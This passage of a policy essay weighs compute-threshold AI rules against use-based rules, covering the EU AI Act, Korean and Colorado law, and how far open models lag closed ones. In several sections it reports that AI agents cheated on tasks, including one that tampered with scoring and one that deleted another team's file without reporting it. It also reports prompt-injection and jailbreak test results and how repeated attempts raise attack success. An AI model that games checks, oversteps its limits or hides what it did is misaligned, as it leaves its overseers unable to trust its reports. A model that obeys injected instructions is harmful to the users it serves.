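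R1 is now an old model, but newer open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a combined index. R1 was 130 days behind on the day of its release. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

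Open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's own index. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Other measurements show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so the longer figure is probably closer to the difference a user would notice. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight model matches the hacking skills closed models had six to seven months earlier.

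None of these figures measures how far small models lag behind the frontier. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time. Epoch AI's data includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a clearly small model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token. It would need more than 500 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is almost certainly below every threshold discussed so far. Its index score in February 2026 was 144.9, about the same as that of Anthropic's largest model six months earlier. But OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind the frontier.

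Epoch AI also lists estimates of training compute beside many of its scores:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
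| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The updated R1 equaled Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with less than a fiftieth of the compute. The scores have wide margins of error (about five points either way for the difference between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4), but these are small compared with the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and R1.

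These comparisons relate compute to ability at known dates, which Hooker's leaderboard did not. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can match models a few months old that were trained with well over that amount, but not the best models available at its own release. When Kimi K2.5 appeared, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 153.7.

The same data allow a rough check for bunching just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight open-weight models from May 2025 to January 2026 cluster between an estimated 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that wanted to use as much compute as possible without crossing the threshold could have used almost twice as much, although a cautious one might leave a wide margin. Several of the eight are also successive versions of the same model, so they don't all reflect independent decisions. Limited budgets and a shortage of chips in China explain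 the cluster at least as well as European law does.

Whether a lag of some months matters depends on the job. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an organization that promotes open models, estimates the lag at 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI agents can complete. Since that length has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, the best closed model can handle tasks about

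2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one. For tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, Mozilla concludes, either kind of model will do. A customer who wants emails sorted would lose nothing by switching, while one who wants a two-day programming project done would notice at once. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, adds that in practice they are less robust than their scores suggest and lose their way more often in long sessions.

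### More computation at the time of use

A model's accuracy can improve after its developer stops training it, with no increase in training compute. R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent on the AIME when it answered each question once. When Guo and colleagues had it answer each question 16 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7 percent, eliminating about 40 percent of the errors.

At two operations per active parameter for each token, 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost

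16 × 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Answering a million questions this way would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute used to train V3. The user decides whether to run this computation, and none of it counts toward a compute threshold.

Repeated attempts help even more when a computer can check the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

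chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. For some of the abilities that worry legislators, such as breaking into a test computer, it is easy to check whether an attempt worked. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

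A model with 3 billion active parameters can write about twelve times as many tokens as V3 for the same amount of computation, so a user can choose a smaller model and make more attempts. But if p is zero because the model lacks some piece of knowledge, a thousand attempts are no better than one, and majority voting can make results worse when the most common answer is wrong. Owners of large models can also use repeated attempts, which raises the best available performance too. Extra computation at use therefore weakens the link between training compute and ability, especially where a program can recognize a right answer, but it doesn't remove the larger model's advantage.

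### The US government's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they lag behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

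The security results were the worst. One test put hostile instructions, such as an order to send phishing emails, in the material an AI agent had to work with. The updated R1 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow them, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training to refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

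CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, but DeepSeek's own paper doesn't contradict CAISI much. There, Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's in May 2024. They say jailbreaks can make R1 produce plans for making explosives and that further fine-tuning could undo its protections. They rate its safety much higher when DeepSeek's separate filter screens its inputs and outputs, but someone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

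R1 seems to support critics of size thresholds because it shows that a highly capable model can fall well below both thresholds and have weak safeguards. But it doesn't show that low compute or small size made the safeguards weak. CAISI's American group included GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. It also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to its estimate for R1, and gpt-oss has less than a fifth of R1's parameters. If the 8 percent is a simple average over the four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. OpenAI therefore seems to have produced a model that is much harder to misuse with about the same training compute.

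### The effect of size and the effect of the developer

The best way to isolate the effect of size is to compare a large and a lighter model from the same developer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a few such comparisons. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

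The figures for Anthropic's models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, and the others from Gray Swan itself:

| Developer | Leading model | Runs with cheating | Lighter or cheaper model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
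| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

The pairs are imperfect because these companies don't publish their models' sizes. Price and position in the product range are only rough guides to size, and Hydrogen's place below Neon is a guess from the names.

Still, the lighter models in the table cheated at rates from 1.1 to 18.6 percent, a wider range than we would expect if size were the main cause. OpenAI's cheaper model cheated less than the leading models of both rivals. The results for the two Google models are consistent with some effect of size. A weaker model may fail at more tasks and so have more chances to cheat.

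Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse show a similar pattern. Sol was slightly easier to jailbreak than Astra, the larger model in its family, and considerably harder than Neon, Google's leading model. A single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against Astra, 2.3 percent against Sol and 5.7 percent against Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9, 3.3 and 6.2 percent.

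InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest cheating rates, but two closed models had even higher rates: Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Openness therefore explains the ranking no better than size does. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could reflect the companies' effort on safety, their training methods, or having more money to spend on both.

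Distillation can leave out safety training that the original model received. In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for safe answers, using a separate scoring model it had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek gave the distilled models only the fine-tuning, though it could have added this round at some expense. A cheap small model can therefore end up less safe for reasons other than its size.

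The developer's importance to safety both supports and weakens the incentive argument. If safety depends on effort, a law that requires effort only above a threshold could lead developers to neglect models below it, as the critics fear. But the companies that do well in Gray Swan's tests seem to protect their cheaper models too. *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same kind of safeguards as its stronger Fable models. Customers lose very little protection when they move from Astra to Sol, but a great deal when they move from Astra to a downloaded copy of R1.

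### Weaker models can do less harm

A model that agrees to everything isn't dangerous if it can't do much. Roughly,

expected harm = chance that the model goes along × damage it can then help to do

In CAISI's jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's model was about twelve times as likely as the American models to comply with harmful requests. It would still be the safer model if its help were less than a twelfth as useful to a criminal. Nobody has measured that usefulness well enough to make the calculation, but it shows how a poorly protected small model could be less of a threat than a well-protected large one.

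According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute warns that cheating by AI models could have worse consequences as the models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because better models could find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. Anthropic uses weaker models as a safeguard. When a request to Opus 5.5 involves risky cybersecurity work, the system sends it to the older and weaker Opus 4.8, and it sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

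Repeated attempts make the second factor more important. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, a single attempt broke the most resistant model 0.3 percent of the time and the least resistant 11.4 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 14 percent of the time against the most resistant model and almost always against the least resistant. A company that runs its own model can suspend an account after ten suspicious requests, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs the model on their own computer. The main protection left in that case is the model's lack of ability.

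That protection doesn't last. If the best open-weight model is six or seven months behind on hacking, an ability that appears in a closed model in January will be available for download by about August. Software companies can use the delay to find and repair weaknesses. The delay also means that a smaller model is less dangerous only compared with the frontier models of the same month.

### Why people choose smaller and open models

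Price is the reason people mention most. O'Claire (2026), in *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models*, describes picking DeepSeek V4 for a web-research tool because it was cheap, then finding that Anthropic and OpenAI charged nearly fifty times as much per token. That is one programmer's experience, and a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower total cost. CAISI found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

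Interconnects describes a market divided by task, in which many people keep paying for the most capable closed model, but once a cheap open model can do a particular job, users move that job to it to save money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mostly in repetitive automation, more for economic reasons than for their ability. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete on price. In September 2026 both released cheaper models within weeks of each other, and Anthropic marketed one of its new models partly on speed.

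Some users want things that a large closed model can't offer at any price. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that works on their phones without a signal. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds its own speech models so that the recordings stay with the communities that provided them.

Compute thresholds do not appear in any of these accounts as a reason for choosing a smaller model. The accounts come mostly from commentators and advocates, and a representative survey of customers might find a few who considered the law. But the law is unlikely to be the main reason, because use of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, by CAISI's count, before California had passed SB 53 and while no American compute threshold was in force.

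Laws other than compute thresholds may well lead users to choose smaller models. For example, a hospital might run a small model on its own computers because health-privacy rules make it reluctant to send patient records to an outside company. Those rules apply regardless of a model's training compute, so repealing every compute threshold would not change the hospital's choice.

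## The EU AI Act: both kinds of rule in one law

The European Union's AI Act regulates both model size and use. It puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It also sets requirements for AI systems built for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, whatever model they run on. A company that moves to a smaller model therefore escapes only some of its duties, and the Act gives regulators several ways to apply the heavier duties to a small model anyway.

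### The rules for models

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The 10²³ FLOP marker in the European Commission's guidelines applies only to models that generate language, or images or video from text, and what a model can do matters more than the number. These rules cover an unusually versatile model below 10²³ FLOP but not a model at 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech. Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

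Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come with the most advanced models and could spread widely, for example to public health or security. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training starts.

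The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

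The EU's threshold gives developers a much stronger reason to keep their models small than SB 53's does, because SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who wrote that thresholds encourage providers to get under the line "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

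A provider that stays at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP still has the Article 53 duties, so it avoids only the systemic-risk duties. Open-weight developers benefit more from staying below the threshold, because a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source license doesn't have to keep the technical documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It loses both exemptions once the model is classified as a systemic risk. Open-weight developers therefore have a reason to stay below the threshold besides limited budgets and scarce chips.

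### The rules for uses

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list regardless of the size of the model it runs on. The provider of a listed system can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts job applications into a common format, but must first document that reasoning. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, as applicant-ranking software generally does.

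These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them, because the technical standards were late and many national regulators were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
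| The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| Duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 (before the amendment, August 2, 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (before the amendment, August 2, 2027) |

Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

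For sixteen months, then, the Commission can fine the maker of a very large model, but the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to hiring tools. During this period the Act has much the same weakness that critics see in size-based rules, because it subjects the largest models to the closest checks and leaves hiring to older data-protection and equality laws.

The postponed rules also give vendors a reason not to fix faults that need a significant redesign. A high-risk system that is on the market before the start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union's amendment makes clear that one sale before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without the new duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended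 for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

A new rule on use took effect on December 2, 2026. It prohibits companies from offering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Training an image model can take as little as 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, so a ban based on that threshold would have missed many of the "nudification" apps that prompted this one.

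### Designating a model below the line

Training compute creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, however little compute its training took. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results, how autonomously the model can act and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider offers it to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

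SB 53 has nothing like this. In the EU, a developer that cuts a training run to just below the threshold and makes up the lost capability with better data could still face the full duties. This answers much of the critics' complaint, at least on paper.

The Commission's power to designate models below the line is limited in practice. Its guidelines say that until it adopts other formal tests, only compute triggers the duty to notify, apart from some large modifications of models already in the systemic-risk group. The Commission therefore has to find dangerous models below the line itself. When it designates one, the duties begin only on the day it informs the provider, whereas a provider above the line has them as soon as it crosses it. If designation took eight months, a developer might have a successor ready before the duties applied to the first model. Work on the criteria has also slipped.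 In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to postpone, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The standard also moves, because the European Commission takes "high-impact capabilities" to mean whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. A model that trails by a few months, as DeepSeek-R1 did, may never count as one of the most advanced, even though it can do everything that put another model in that group a year earlier. A moving standard makes sense for hacking if software companies have used the interval to fix weaknesses in their software, but it makes much less sense for help with a biological weapon, which is about as dangerous a year later.

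### Rebutting the presumption and moving the line

The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk group. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider, who can submit test scores or forecasts of the model's abilities. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider can't rely on safeguards, because a model with good safeguards still has the dangerous abilities that make them necessary. The provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties until the Commission accepts the argument.

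This procedure should reduce bunching a little. A developer with a mediocre model trained at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can lawfully seek an exemption instead of retraining it at 9.9 × 10²⁴. But if preparing the case costs more than cutting the training run by a tenth, some developers will still prefer the smaller run.

Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can do so without a new law, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. This process is faster than the one in California, where only the Legislature can change SB 53's definition.

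The Commission has not yet used this power, despite pressure to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The same February note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In California, there is pressure to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the EU's current level.

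### What counts toward the total

Hooker complained in 2024 that governments had not settled which compute counts. The European Commission's guidelines settle much of this. A provider checking whether a model has reached 10²⁵ FLOP generally has to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the provider's own fine-tuning. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

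The treatment of synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes, can push a model over the line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Some of that text came from a model with 200 billion active parameters, which wrote 5 trillion tokens. The developer kept the best tenth. At two operations per parameter for each token, and counting the discarded text as the guidelines require, that adds:

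2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. If the developer counted only the text it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the model would stay below the threshold. The developer could also exclude all 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate the synthetic text if that text were publicly accessible, because the Commission reasons that nobody can tell it apart from other public text. Few developers would give rivals an expensive dataset to avoid regulation, but those that already publish their data qualify for this exemption without doing anything more.

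Distillation gets gentler treatment. If the 200-billion-parameter model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and wrote 100 billion tokens of private answers for a smaller model to learn from, the smaller model's developer would count

2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 4 × 10²² FLOP

for writing the answers and nothing for training the model that wrote them. The part that counts is less than a seven-thousandth of the part that doesn't.

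Pistillo and Villalobos had recommended the opposite before the guidelines appeared. They estimate that reusing a larger model in this way can save up to about ten times the training compute, and they wanted regulators to take that saving into account. Under their method, a distilled model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own compute could count as 2 × 10²⁵. It would track ability better, but regulators would need to estimate how much the larger model helped, which varies from case to case, and providers could also dispute that estimate.

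However, a provider can't always avoid the rules by shrinking a covered model. The guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, so a compressed version would probably remain covered. The case for treating a small model as separate is stronger if it starts with a new training run and then learns from the larger model's answers.

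These rules prevent one of the two kinds of gaming that Appenzeller predicted, because a company that has a firm abroad do part of the training must count that firm's compute. Companies can still use the other kind, distillation.

The compute a model uses to answer questions still doesn't count toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on each answer. A company with millions of customers would be unlikely to accept that cost just to avoid Article 55, but it might be tolerable for a model that answers a few very valuable questions.

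### Who has which duties when a vendor screens job applicants

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant, usually meaning it took more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

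Take a software vendor in Lyon that wants to sell a tool for ranking job applicants. It downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It then fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old applications of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A third of the original compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 20,000 times what the vendor used. The vendor would have to train the model on about three billion applications to become its provider, so the company that originally trained the model remains the provider.

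The vendor is still the provider of a high-risk system because it sells a product for hiring. From December 2027 it has to manage the product's risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that a person can overrule it. If the supermarket chain with 4,000 applicants buys the tool, the chain is the deployer. It has to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the results and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. An applicant whom the chain rejects based on the ranking can ask for an explanation.

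The vendor could have chosen a larger base model, with the following effect:

| Company | Base model of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Base model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Basic duties for general-purpose models, fewer if the license is open | Basic duties plus the systemic-risk duties |
| Vendor in Lyon | All the duties for a high-risk system | The same |
| Supermarket chain | All the duties of a deployer | The same |

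Neither the vendor nor the supermarket saves any paperwork by choosing the smaller model. If the larger model makes fewer mistakes about applicants, it has a slight advantage under the high-risk rules, because the vendor has to show that its product is accurate enough. The argument that size thresholds push users toward smaller models is therefore weak for hiring in Europe once these rules apply. A vendor could still switch to the smaller model because the larger one costs more or arrives later, but the high-risk rules would apply to its product either way.

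The supermarket can take on extra duties without realizing it. If it fine-tunes a model and uses the result to rank applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. A human resources manager who pastes applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking may also make the company a provider, since the Act treats anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use as its provider. A careful employer will avoid this by buying a finished product.

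The two sets of rules also set different maximum fines for small companies. A small firm that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. With €20 million in turnover, the vendor could be fined at most €600,000. For a model provider of the same size, the maximum is the higher of the two figures, €15 million, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

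### How many models will cross the lines

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 165 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. Their central estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP is 81 models, with a range of 45 to 148. In April 2025, about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 had exceeded 10²⁶.

They assume that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of two earlier estimates, and that developers use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models they release. They divide that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of the total. The forecast for 10²⁶ may be too high if other developers follow Anthropic, which kept most of its 2026 models below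 that level.

Not all of these models will reach the EU, but 165 models would be more than four for each person now in the evaluation unit. A threshold that rose with the largest training run would be easier to administer, since Kumar and Manning forecast that only 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of that run.

They also warn that compute rules could make it "less attractive for companies to release in-scope models", which would make their forecast too high. They offer this caveat without an estimate of the effect or an example. It also concerns releases, which companies could limit without making their models smaller. A company might train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sell it everywhere except Europe.

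### Models withheld from Europe

Several companies have kept AI products out of Europe, but the compute threshold doesn't appear to be the reason in the best-known cases. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data-protection law and its use of Europeans' data for training. Meta's releases fit that explanation. The Llama 3.2 license withheld the image-reading models, including one with only 11 billion parameters, from people and companies based in the EU. Llama 3.1 405B, a text model trained with about four times the 10²⁵ threshold, had no such restriction.

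Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the license for Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model it released in June 2025. That model has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on about 20 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. This is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and the United Kingdom has no compute threshold.

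All these decisions came before August 2025, when the model duties began to apply, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave now that the Commission can fine them. No developer seems to have said publicly that it kept a model below 10²⁵ FLOP because of the Act, but a company that had done so would have little reason to announce it.

Keeping a model in-house may not be enough to avoid the Act either. The guidelines count a model as being on the EU market if its developer uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, asks whether the Act covers the unreleased OpenAI model that had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. If the Act did apply to that model, the EU's incident rules would suit the case better than California's,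 because the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, as serious incidents even if nobody was hurt.

### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also combines the two kinds of rule. It puts duties on companies that offer "high-impact" AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and loan decisions. It also requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and to set up a system for handling safety incidents. A government decree sets the compute threshold for the large-model duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's.

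The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that violates the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run would not shrink the run to avoid such a fine, so if training runs don't cluster just below the Korean threshold, that would be little evidence of how developers respond to a stricter law.

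### Whether duties should follow the application

In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued that most duties should depend on how a model is used. The Act was still a draft, and one version would have treated a general-purpose model as high-risk simply because someone might use it for a high-risk purpose. They objected that its developer would then have to analyze and guard against the risks of every conceivable use, from medicine to hiring, including many that no customer had in mind. Hardly any company could do that well, and the largest could most easily afford it.

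They proposed minimum standards, such as transparency, for all large generative models. The heavier duties would apply only to high-risk uses of a model, and would fall mainly on the companies using it that way. Everyone involved would also have to share the information the others needed to comply. They made an exception for discrimination, where they thought some duties could fall on the model's developer, because biased training data affects every product built on the model.

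Their objection is not about model size. The draft had no compute threshold when they wrote, and the objection would apply equally to a rule that put high-risk duties on every general-purpose model. The final Act is close to their proposal for ordinary uses, with basic duties for models and heavy duties for listed applications. It differs mainly in adding the systemic-risk duties.

Critics replied at the time that companies that use or build on a model can't fix flaws inside it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued in an April 2023 policy brief that regulating only applications would let developers profit from their models while avoiding responsibility for the data and design choices behind them. More than 50 experts and institutions signed the brief.

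The vendor in Lyon can submit pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the women score lower, it can remove the names or fine-tune the model again. But it can't inspect the original training data, and the model may still infer an applicant's sex from a sports club or a career break. A hundred other vendors using the same model would each have to discover the same fault. Because this model is below the systemic-risk line, the Act doesn't require its developer to look for the fault.

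The Act partly addresses this by requiring companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The European Union's 2026 amendment added fines for companies that don't. This should help a vendor that pays a large developer for its model, but it will help less when the vendor has downloaded the model free from a company on another continent that doesn't know the vendor is using it.

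The proposal by Hacker and colleagues works reasonably well for most harms from hiring software, because the vendor and the employer can at least measure the unfairness and stop using the product. It is much less useful against a cyberattack, where the deployer is the attacker.

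## Colorado's AI Act and New York City's hiring law: rules on use

Colorado and New York City have passed laws that regulate AI by its use, as critics of size thresholds recommend. Neither law mentions training compute. Colorado's AI Act covered lending, hiring, housing and several other fields, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion and has applied since July 2023.

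### What Colorado counted as high-risk

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied its duties to "high-risk" AI systems, those that made, or were a substantial factor in, a consequential decision. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident could get education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or on the cost or terms. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the result. Having an employee approve every score would therefore not have been enough to exempt a lender from the act.

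The act defined AI just as broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Suppose a credit model has 200 parameters and its developer trains it on 100,000 past loans, going through them 50 times. The usual formula gives

6 × 200 × 100,000 × 50 = 6 × 10⁹ FLOP

This is less than a quadrillionth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the model helped decide who got a loan, Colorado's act would have given the developer and the lender the same duties as for a frontier model doing the same job.

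### One lender under the 2024 act

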